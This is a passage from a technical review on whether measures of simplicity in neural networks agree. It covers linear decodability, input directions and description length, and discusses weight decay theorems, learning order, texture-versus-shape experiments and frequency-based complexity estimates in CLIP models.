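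On photographs of faces, networks tended to use ethnicity over gender, and gender over age, and the widths of the regions had the same order. None of these features fully explained the networks' accuracy on the training distribution, so Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled feature. They estimated complexity only for the dSprites features.

Colour in dSprites is simple by all three measures. A linear classifier can identify white, red, green and blue from the total amounts of red, green and blue in the image. These totals depend on only three directions in the 12,288-dimensional input space, and a program can compute them in a few lines. Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference for colour by Kolmogorov complexity, but linear decodability or the number of directions would also predict it.

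### Small weights

Many training procedures use weight decay to keep the weights small. Small weights could connect the number of directions with description length, because a weight of zero takes almost no bits to describe, and an input direction has no effect if the first layer's weights along it are zero.

Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), makes this connection exact for a small class of networks. Their first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, and their biases make each hidden unit compute an AND. For example, a unit with weights 1 and −1 on the first two bits is active when the first is 1 and the second is 0. The output is the OR of the hidden units, or the negation of that OR. Each network therefore corresponds to a logical formula, with one non-zero first-layer weight for each occurrence of a variable. The smallest possible sum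 of squared first-layer weights for a function equals the length of its shortest formula of this kind.

A single bit has a formula of length 1. XOR has length 4, because its formula is "x₁ and not x₂, or x₂ and not x₁". Majority on seven bits needs an AND for each of the 35 ways to choose four bits, so its length is 35 × 4 = 140. The parity of all seven bits needs 64 ANDs of seven variables each, so its length is 448, the highest possible.

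Like LZ complexity, this ranking makes XOR much simpler than majority, which contradicts the linear probe. An ordinary ReLU network can compute majority by adding up the bits and comparing the sum with a threshold, but the ternary network has no unit that does this, so which functions have small weights depends on what the hidden units can compute. With two bits, formula length and linear decodability do not conflict, because the only two nonlinear functions, XOR and its negation, also have the longest formulas. They start to conflict at three bits, where majority is linear but has length 6, while XOR still has length 4.

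Mingard also drew 100 million random networks of this kind with four input bits. All but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions came up at least once, and functions with short formulas tended to be far more common. But a short formula does not guarantee that a function is common. Parities were rarer than other functions with equally long formulas, because a hidden unit that depends on only some of a parity's bits is active for some inputs with the wrong answer, so nearly every random unit spoils the function.

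In this model, weight decay multiplies the probability of learning a function by roughly exp(−λK), where K is the length of the function's shortest formula and λ is the strength of the decay. Mingard tested this effect on seven-bit functions, using random sampling instead of gradient descent because the weights are not continuous. Without weight decay, the networks eventually learned parities of up to four bits but did no better than chance on six or seven. With weight decay, they learned the four-bit parity perfectly, and their weights matched the eight ANDs in its shortest formula. Weight decay did not help with the longest parities, and for the parity of all seven bits, more training data lowered accuracy on new inputs.

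A more general theorem relates weights to Kolmogorov complexity itself. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) considers transformers that apply the same block repeatedly and have unlimited memory, so they can run any program. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ. Among all the networks that compute a function f, the smallest sum of weight sizes satisfies

min Σᵢ |θᵢ|ᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

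where p is at least 1 and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. If every non-zero weight is −δ or δ, the left side is simply the number of non-zero weights.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. A program can simulate a network with N non-zero weights using a list of them. Each weight takes about log₂ N bits, mostly to record its position, so the list takes about N log₂ N bits. Conversely, a network can store a program of about N log₂ N bits in the positions of N non-zero weights, and the rest of the network then runs that program.

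The theorem holds only in the limit of very long programs. For a program of 2²⁰ bits, about a million, the formula gives 52,000 non-zero weights. Musat's construction uses about n / (log₂ n − 4 log₂ log₂ n) non-zero weights to store n bits, which is about 387,000 for this program, more than seven times as many. The theorem also concerns the best possible weights, which gradient descent may not find. For networks that do not loop, Musat points to a result by Jacot that relates a ResNet's weight size to the size of the smallest binary circuit that approximates the same function.

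Small weights and random weights are also different explanations. Musat considers very wide looped networks whose weights are independent draws from one distribution. Either almost none of these networks have small total weight, or almost none ever produce output. The theorem therefore doesn't show that short programs are common among random networks.

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, prove a related result about the length of a network's description rather than the size of its weights. They translate programs made of loops, comparisons and simple arithmetic into ReLU networks, and prove that each resulting network can be described in at most a constant times L³V² ln B bits, where L is the number of statements in the program, V is the number of variables and B is the largest value any variable takes.

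Suppose we label n random whole numbers up to N as prime or not prime and choose the ReLU network with the shortest description that fits the labels. Chatterjee and Sudijono show that its average error on new numbers is at most proportional to (ln N)/n. Always answering "not prime" has an error of about 1/ln N, so the guarantee is useful only if n is much larger than (ln N)², which is about 190 for numbers up to a million. A preference for short descriptions would therefore make a ReLU network generalise on such tasks, but the result does not show that gradient descent has this preference, and the experiments with parity are a reason to doubt it.

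Small weights can also favour few input directions. In Morwani and colleagues' theorem, the classifier with the largest margin for a fixed size of weights uses only one direction. But that proof concerns one-hidden-layer networks with continuous weights, so we cannot combine it with Musat's theorem to show that the two measures agree in a single network.

Weight size also depends on how strongly a feature appears in the input, while program length barely does. If we multiply a feature's values by 64, a network can use it with weights 1/64 as large, but the length of the shortest program changes by only a few bits. Hermann and colleagues' networks favoured amplified features, as we would expect from a preference for small weights. This preference may explain both why the measures usually agree and why networks sometimes depart from all three.

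### Linear structure comes first in training

Networks may also end up with functions that are simple by every measure because gradient descent learns linear structure early. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's performance a linear classifier could explain. Let F be the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's prediction and Y the label. Their measure is

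μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L).

Here I(F; Y) is the average number of bits that the network's prediction reveals about the label, and I(F; Y | L) is the number it reveals to someone who already knows the linear classifier's prediction. If the second number is zero, the linear classifier explains all of the network's performance.

On two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, μ stayed close to I(F; Y) until the network predicted the labels about as well as the linear classifier did. When the task was to separate the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance at that point. A random classifier that was equally informative about the labels would have explained 31%. As training continued, μ levelled off but didn't fall, even when the network eventually fit every training label, so the network kept what it had learned from the linear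 structure as it learned more.

The 80% figure somewhat favors the linear classifier. Several linear classifiers do equally well on that task, so Nakkiran and colleagues chose the one that best matched the network at the end of the early phase. On the other tasks they used the single best linear classifier for the data, which does not depend on the network. They also note that the network's decision boundary may be far from linear even when its predictions mostly agree with a linear classifier's.

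Learning the linear feature first can prevent the network from learning another. With the usual loss for two classes, the gradient with respect to the output has size 1/(1 + exp(y·f(x))). It falls from 0.5 when the output is zero to less than 0.007 when y·f(x) reaches 5. Once a linear feature has pushed every training example to that level, very little gradient remains for learning a second feature. If the linear feature is wrong for some examples, the gradient from those examples stays large.

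The number of directions and the description length can also grow together during training. In a two-layer network without activation functions, the output is W₂W₁x, and we can split the target into components, each with a singular value s that measures its strength. If the initial weights are small, the learned strength a of a component at first grows roughly as da/dt = 2sa, so it takes time proportional to 1/s to become large. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes how the network learns the components one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Between components, training slows near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero although the loss could still fall.

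After r steps, the network uses about r input directions. If it has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, its function can be described with about 200r numbers, compared with 10,000 for an arbitrary linear map. In this network, lower rank therefore means a shorter description. Linear decodability doesn't distinguish the components, because an unpenalised linear probe could read all of them perfectly from the input.

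This pattern depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* also analyses spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of Muon. Spectral gradient descent gives every singular direction of an update the same size, so the network learns all the components at once and avoids the saddle points. Training is faster, but the function no longer becomes complex gradually. Any agreement between the measures that comes from learning components in order could therefore weaken if Muon replaces gradient descent.

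Saddle-to-saddle learning may be more general. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) mentions it as a proposed mechanism for simplicity bias across architectures, but notes that researchers use several non-equivalent notions of simplicity. Nonlinear networks learn Abbe and colleagues' staircase functions in the same stepwise way, but the order in which they learn the steps does not simply follow program length.

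Other research describes the order of learning in terms of the data. According to *Position* (2026), an argument for studying training dynamics, Refinetti and colleagues found that networks first learn how the averages of the classes differ, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later more complicated statistics. A difference in averages is enough for a linear classifier to work. Studies of spectral bias find that networks learn low-frequency functions before high-frequency ones. *Position* points out that neither result simply generalises the other, since the first concerns the statistics of the data and the second concerns the frequencies in the learned function.

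The same paper suggests another explanation. Networks might learn whatever patterns are most common in the training data, and simple patterns might be the most common, either because they are more common in nature or because of how people collect data. To test this, an experimenter could make a complex pattern more common than a simple one and see which the network learns first.

### The choice of test cases

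Researchers usually test simplicity bias with one obviously simple feature and one obviously complex one. For example, if a network prefers the colours in dSprites or the brightness bands beside MNIST digits, every measure seems to have predicted that preference.

The choice of functions can greatly change how well two measures appear to agree. If we rank the single bit, majority, XOR, seven-bit parity and a random function by the accuracy of the best linear threshold, and then by LZ complexity, the correlation between the rankings is only about 0.4. Without majority and the random function, the correlation is exactly 1, so a benchmark with only the other three functions would make the two measures look interchangeable.

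The inputs can also make the measures agree. Morwani and colleagues gave their networks the activations that a ResNet-50's last layer, a linear classifier, uses to make its predictions. Their results are therefore weak evidence that linear decodability and dependence on few directions go together in general.

Even a carefully matched pair can differ in more than simplicity. A linear coordinate may separate the classes by a wider margin than its competitor, so a preference for it could be a preference for wide margins. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which the bias persisted even when the linear coordinate had a smaller margin than a 3-slab coordinate. This result makes margin an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show which kind of simplicity matters.

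Paren expects the measures to be highly correlated, and this therefore needs to be tested with functions chosen to vary on each measure separately. None of the studies by Teney and colleagues, Scimeca and colleagues or Mingard measured all three (linear decodability, the number of input directions and description length) in the same networks.

Seven-bit functions would be a practical starting point, since an experimenter can calculate their LZ complexity from the full output table. The set should include many functions like majority and XOR, on which linear decodability and LZ complexity disagree. The experimenter would train networks of a single architecture on each function, probe their layers on held-out inputs and find the projection that determines their output. Binary inputs require an extra control, because projecting onto one direction can distinguish all 128 of them. Adding noise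 to the inputs would provide that control, since the direction's smallest weights would no longer reliably separate neighbouring inputs.

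## Where the measures disagree on natural data

We can't choose the features in photographs to make the measures split, as we could with seven-bit functions. We have to take the features that the dataset contains, and several of them usually predict the label at once. Experiments on natural images have produced several apparent disagreements between the measures. Some arise from comparing features that were not equally predictive, and others from a poor estimate of complexity.

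### How to test agreement

An experimenter can test agreement on a real task in five steps:

1. List the features before training, such as the object's colour, texture, shape and size, and the background.
2. Choose training images in which every feature predicts the label equally often.
3. Score each feature by each measure. For linear decodability, probe an untrained network at a stated layer. For input directions, train a network to predict that feature alone and find the smallest projection P that preserves its predictions. For description length, calculate a prequential code length and subtract the final loss.
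4. Train new networks on the labels and measure their reliance on each feature by randomising it.
5. Rank the features by each score and by reliance, then compare the rankings.

The second step is the hardest with photographs. Suppose each of five features predicts the correct class for 90% of the images, and their errors are independent within each class. All five are then correct for only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the images. The other 41% must show unusual combinations of features, such as a bird against a background typical of another class, and few collections contain that many such images.

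For the last step, let dᵢ be the difference between feature i's positions in two rankings of n features. The rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose decodability ranks five features as colour, background, texture, shape and size, and reliance gives the same order but with texture and shape swapped. Two features each move by one place, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Of the 120 ways to order five features, only the identical order and the four with one adjacent swap have a correlation of at least 0.9, so a random ranking would match this well about 4% of the time.

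A random ranking of three features has a one-in-six chance of perfectly matching the order in which a network relies on them. This weakened the evidence from Hermann and Lampinen's order of colour, shape and texture, and it also applies to Scimeca and colleagues' ranking of ethnicity, gender and age in photographs of faces. If an experimenter tries three measures whose rankings are independent, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is 1 − (5/6)³, or 42%. With four features, a single random ranking would match perfectly one time in 24.

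A low correlation may also come from noisy scores. If two untrained copies of a network rank the features differently, neither ranking is precise enough to show close agreement with reliance. Experimenters should therefore repeat the probes and the training with several sets of initial weights.

### Texture and shape

Hermann and Lampinen used probes to decode shape more accurately than texture from untrained networks, but networks trained on ImageNet have a reputation for classifying images by texture rather than shape. This reputation comes mainly from a 2018 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. They used style transfer, which repaints one image in the visual style of another, to make pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks classified these pictures by texture more often than by shape, while people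 did the opposite.

The usual score for this test is shape bias, which *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) defines as

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape and N_texture are the numbers of answers that match each class. The score leaves out all other answers. If a network names the shape in 150 of 1,000 pictures, the texture in 350 and something else in 500, its shape bias is 30%, although it recognised neither object half the time.

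The reversal is not necessarily evidence against untrained decodability. Hermann and Lampinen made their features equally predictive, but note that the relationship between features and labels in ImageNet is unknown. If texture predicts ImageNet labels better than shape does, a network may favour texture even though it is harder to decode. The word "texture" also covers different things in synthetic and natural images. A region of at most 10 by 10 pixels was enough to identify a texture in the synthetic images, but may not be enough to identify fur or bark.

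Probing the trained network does not remove the conflict. Hermann and Lampinen cite earlier work in which shape was easier to decode than texture from the convolutional layers of a network trained on ImageNet. A linear classifier could therefore decode shape from the network, even if texture determined the network's answers to pictures whose shape and texture conflicted.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the style transfer used to make the conflicting pictures also copied colours and pieces of outline from the texture's object. It spread the texture over the background too, so the texture covered a larger area than the shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* shows examples in which the outlines of the texture's object are still visible. When *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic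 Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture from the background, shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks, although a measure of how well networks represent shape should not change much when only the background does.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 ordinary ImageNet photographs. They cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt global shape and a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They blurred surface detail with a filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by making the image grey. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images:

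| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. But their own checks suggest that the two tests were not equally severe. On a scale where the original image scores 1, shuffling a 6 × 6 grid reduced the measures of shape to 0.18, while a filter with nearly the settings used in the experiment reduced the measures of texture to only 0.52. Some of the difference between 28% and 80% may therefore reflect how much information each change removed.

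Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to correct for this. They describe each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculate J, the spread between the class averages divided by the spread within the classes. The damage done by a change to the images is then

SDI = 1 − J_changed / J_original.

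If J falls from 4 to 3, for example, the SDI is 0.25. For changes with similar SDI, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending the image along a grid. This suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

However, Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffled grid with a smoother distortion, which may account for part of the reversal. At one representative pair of settings, before any matching by SDI, blurring already reduced accuracy more than the distortion did in four of the five networks. Their blur also weakened edges, reducing one measure of shape to 0.57 of its original value. They also fitted the space in which they calculate J to the same 800 original images, using up to 512 dimensions. With so many dimensions for so few images, J_original may be too high, and the SDI may partly measure how far an image has moved from the exact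 pixels used in the fit.

The question is therefore still open. Testing which feature determines the network's prediction when two conflict is different from measuring how much accuracy the network loses without a given feature, and that loss depends on how the experimenter removes the feature.

The comparisons between training procedures are more useful for judging untrained decodability. The two ResNet-50s in the table have the same architecture, so they should give similar probe scores before training, yet after training they kept 28% and 62% of their accuracy without local shape. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s from scratch on other kinds of image, and found that the networks relied more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial and satellite images. A probe on an untrained network cannot predict these differences from the architecture alone. It would need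 the images from each task, and would still miss the effect of the training procedure.

### The amount of training data

In Marty and colleagues' experiments, networks switched from relying on colour to relying on shape as the training set grew. A probe on the untrained network gives the same result at every training set size, because neither the network's initial weights nor the probe's own training data depend on how many labelled examples the network is later trained on. With only these two features, the rank correlation between decodability and reliance therefore falls from 1 to −1 at the switching point.

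K(f) does not change with the size of the training set either. A researcher who compares decodability with K(f) may therefore find that the two agree perfectly at every dataset size, while neither predicts which features a network relies on when trained on a large dataset.

The theory predicts no switch if the two features are equally predictive, which is another reason to equalise predictivity in an agreement test. An experimenter who can't do this with the available photographs could train on several dataset sizes to see whether the ranking of the features by reliance is stable. Marty and colleagues' digits were artificial, so the dataset size at which a network would switch features on ordinary photographs is unknown.

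### Pretraining

Pretraining a network on a large collection of images changes its starting weights, and therefore which features a probe can read and how many examples the network needs to learn something new. It does not change K(f) for the target function. For example, the shortest program that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds is the same whether or not we pretrain a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

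A fairer comparison uses the conditional complexity K(f | w), the length of the shortest program that computes f when it can consult the pretrained weights w. Since the program is free to ignore the weights,

K(f | w) ≤ K(f) + constant.

K(f | w) can also be far smaller than K(f). If one of a pretrained network's 2,048 final units responds only to waterbirds, a program can compute f by running the network and reading that unit. Identifying the unit takes only log₂ 2048 = 11 bits. A prequential code that starts from pretrained weights should therefore be compared with K(f | w). Voita and Titov's comparison of trained and random ELMo layers shows how large the effect can be.

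Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from comparing a score that takes the pretrained weights as given with one that does not. But pretraining can also make a feature harder to read. Hermann and Lampinen saw this in their synthetic tasks and suggest it may be why pretraining sometimes helps less than expected. K(f | w) cannot rise in the same way, because a program can still compute the feature from the original pixels. Decodability and conditional complexity can therefore really disagree about a feature that pretraining suppresses.

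There is little direct evidence on photographs. Burgert and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining made networks slightly less dependent on local shape than training from scratch did, but they did not measure decodability or learning speed. An experimenter could fill this gap by training the same architecture from random and from pretrained weights, then scoring the same features in both networks.

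### Complexity and importance in a ResNet-50

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and extracted 10,000 features from its penultimate layer, rather than choosing features in advance. There are about five times as many features as units in that layer. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and a combination of these directions with non-negative weights approximates the activations for any image.

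They then trained linear probes to predict each feature's value z from earlier layers. If I_ℓ is the information that a probe can extract about z from layer ℓ, and there are n layers, the feature's complexity is

complexity(z) = 1 − (I₁ + I₂ + … + I_n) / n.

Suppose the network has four layers and the information ranges from 0 to 1. A feature with values of 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1 has a complexity of 0.05. A feature with values of 0, 0, 0.2 and 1 has a complexity of 0.7, because a probe can read it well only from the last layer.

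The simplest features responded to lines, watermarks, blurred backgrounds and colours such as those of grass and sky. The most complex responded to insect legs and whiskers. Fel and colleagues measured a feature's importance by its average contribution to the network's score for a class, which they could calculate exactly because the last layer is linear. Complex features tended to be less important at the end of training, but there was no such relationship after the first of the 90 passes through the data.

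During training, the most important 1% of features became simpler, meaning that probes could read them from progressively earlier layers. The network may have relied on those features because they were simple, or it may have made them readable in earlier layers because it relied on them. Probing the final network cannot distinguish these explanations. Fel and colleagues also caution that their measure assumes each layer makes features as easy as possible for a linear probe to read, which is clearly false early in training.

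Predictivity and frequency may contribute too. A whisker detector is inactive in most images, so its average contribution to the score is low even if it is decisive for cats. To test for simplicity bias, we would need to compare simple and complex features that appear equally often and predict the labels equally well.

The watermark detectors may be a case where measured complexity disagrees with description length. A program that recognises text in any font and at any position would presumably be much longer than one that checks for green pixels, but both kinds of feature had low complexity in this network. However, the detectors may respond to something simpler, such as thin pale strokes, which a short program could also detect. An experimenter could test this by showing them strokes that do not form letters.

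### Output variation in CLIP models

The disagreement that Chang and colleagues found in fine-tuned CLIP models concerns two estimates of one model's complexity. To calculate the older estimate, they took two photographs x₁ and x₂ of different classes and blended one into the other in small steps. If z₀, z₁, …, z_m are the network's scores for a class along the way, the output variation is

S = Σ |z_{q+1} − z_q| / ‖x₁ − x₂‖,

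averaged over many pairs. The estimate treats a model with less variation as simpler.

Their own measure, the frequency ratio, uses a Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves, to separate each image into coarse, intermediate and fine detail. They blend only one of these parts at a time, then divide the variation for coarse detail by the variation for fine detail. A higher ratio means a stronger simplicity bias.

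To strengthen the bias, they smoothed the activation functions of two ResNets. For a vision transformer, they reduced the scale of its layer normalisation. The table compares the weakest setting with the strongest after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10:

| Model | Score from output variation | Coarse detail | Fine detail | Frequency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.31 to 0.31 | 3.28 to 3.22 | 2.06 to 1.33 | 1.59 to 2.42 |
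| ResNet-101 | 0.23 to 0.24 | 4.24 to 4.03 | 7.45 to 3.00 | 0.57 to 1.34 |
| Vision transformer | 0.28 to 0.32 | 3.11 to 2.55 | 1.18 to 0.77 | 2.64 to 3.31 |

For ResNet-50, the ratio rises almost entirely because the network becomes less sensitive to fine detail. Chang and colleagues explain that this barely changes the total output variation because coarse detail dominates it. For ResNet-101, however, the ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.58 at an intermediate setting, possibly because of numerical instability.

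Output variation also mixes the size of a function with its shape. On the interval from 0 to 1, the straight line 10t has a variation of 10. The wave 0.1 sin(20πt) goes up and down ten times, but its variation is only 4, so the estimate would rank it as simpler.

Fine-tuning can reverse the ranking of two models, even by the frequency ratio. Chang and colleagues' sensitivities for CIFAR-10 give ratios of about 0.82 for ResNet-50 and 1.12 for ResNet-101 before fine-tuning, and 1.59 and 0.57 afterward. A claim that one architecture has a stronger simplicity bias should therefore specify the stage of training.

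### Effective degree

*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* also blends pairs of inputs, but fits a polynomial to the network's output along the path. With u = 2t − 1, where t runs from 0 to 1, the fit is c₀ + c₁T₁(u) + c₂T₂(u) + …, where each Tₖ is a standard polynomial of degree k. T₁(u) is u, and T₂(u) is 2u² − 1. The effective degree and its normalised version are

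ED = Σ k|cₖ| and ED_norm = Σ k|cₖ| / Σ |cₖ|.

For coefficients of 2, 1 and 0.5, the effective degree is 1×1 + 2×0.5 = 2, and the normalised version is 2/3.5 ≈ 0.57. Doubling the function's output doubles the effective degree but leaves the normalised version unchanged. The normalised version also correctly ranks the line below the wave. The line 10t is 5 + 5u, so it scores 0.5, while the wave has many high-degree terms and scores above 10.

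Across 27 training configurations of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, effective degree correlated more strongly with the gap between training and test accuracy than sharpness (how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly) or weight size did. For CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet with blended training images, effective degree correlated positively with the gap, while sharpness correlated negatively. The paper reports the best result from several versions of each measure, so the correlations are probably somewhat stronger than an experimenter would find after choosing one version beforehand.

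Training with a penalty on effective degree also raised a small vision transformer's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 87.8% to 90.8%. But the penalty did not change which feature a network used on Shah and colleagues' stacked digits and photographs. With or without it, accuracy was about 48% with random digits and over 99.8% with random photographs. Effective degree can therefore help predict a model's accuracy on new images from the same source, but it does not measure reliance on particular features.

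Effective degree and output variation share a limitation, which is that both rely on blended images. Halfway along the path, the input resembles a double exposure, which the network may never encounter in use. Replacing the real photographs at the ends of the path with random noise weakened the correlation slightly, which suggests that the choice of inputs matters.

### Tasks that need less simplicity bias

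Chang and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Teney and others changed the strength of simplicity bias by learning new activation functions for fully connected networks. A preference for simple functions helped on image tasks, but the best strength differed between tasks, which makes errors in measuring it matter more. Teney and others measured the bias by output variation, so the size of a network's outputs may have affected their estimates of how much bias each task needs.

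Chang and colleagues found similar differences with their CLIP models. On CIFAR-10 and two newer test sets for the same classes, ResNet-50's average accuracy rose from 90.7% to 92.1% with fairly strong smoothing. On iWildCam, a set of pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, both ResNets did best with only slight smoothing, and the vision transformer did best with a slightly weaker simplicity bias than it had originally. The vision transformer result is uncertain, because its average score varied by only about 1.5 points across the settings and did not rise or fall steadily. Smoothing had a much larger effect on accuracy under adversarial attack. Under one standard attack, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 41.2% without smoothing to 26.6% with fairly strong smoothing.

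One suggested explanation is that iWildCam needs more sensitivity to fine detail because its images are larger and more intricate than CIFAR-10's, which are 32 by 32 pixels. If so, the useful quantity may be the scale of the detail that identifies the classes. A task could need fine detail and still be solvable by a short program.

### Estimation error and real disagreement

An experimenter can test an estimate of complexity by changing a model in a way that should barely affect its complexity. Doubling all of a classifier's scores is a good test because it changes no predicted class and adds only a few bits to the shortest program. It also doubles the output variation and the unnormalised effective degree, so a disagreement that disappears after correcting for scale was an estimation error. The frequency ratio and the normalised effective degree pass this test. Applying the normalised effective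 degree to the smoothed CLIP models would show whether their complexity also changes on a second measure that does not depend on scale.

Passing the test does not make either measure an estimate of K(f). A short program can check whether neighbouring pixels alternate between black and white, but a network that does this has a low frequency ratio because it responds to the finest detail in the image. The low ratio correctly describes the detail the network uses, and is misleading only if we read it as a measure of program length.

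Texture may be the most important example in natural images. Fel and colleagues mention networks' preference for texture over shape as an example of favouring simpler features, but the frequency ratio counts sensitivity to fine detail as complexity. Burgert and colleagues define texture partly by its fine detail, and they measure the remaining high-frequency energy to check that they have reduced texture. A network that switched from shape to texture would therefore probably become more complex by the frequency ratio, even if texture were easier to compute in its early layers. More accurate estimates would not remove this disagreement, because a feature can be easy for a network to compute and still depend on fine detail.
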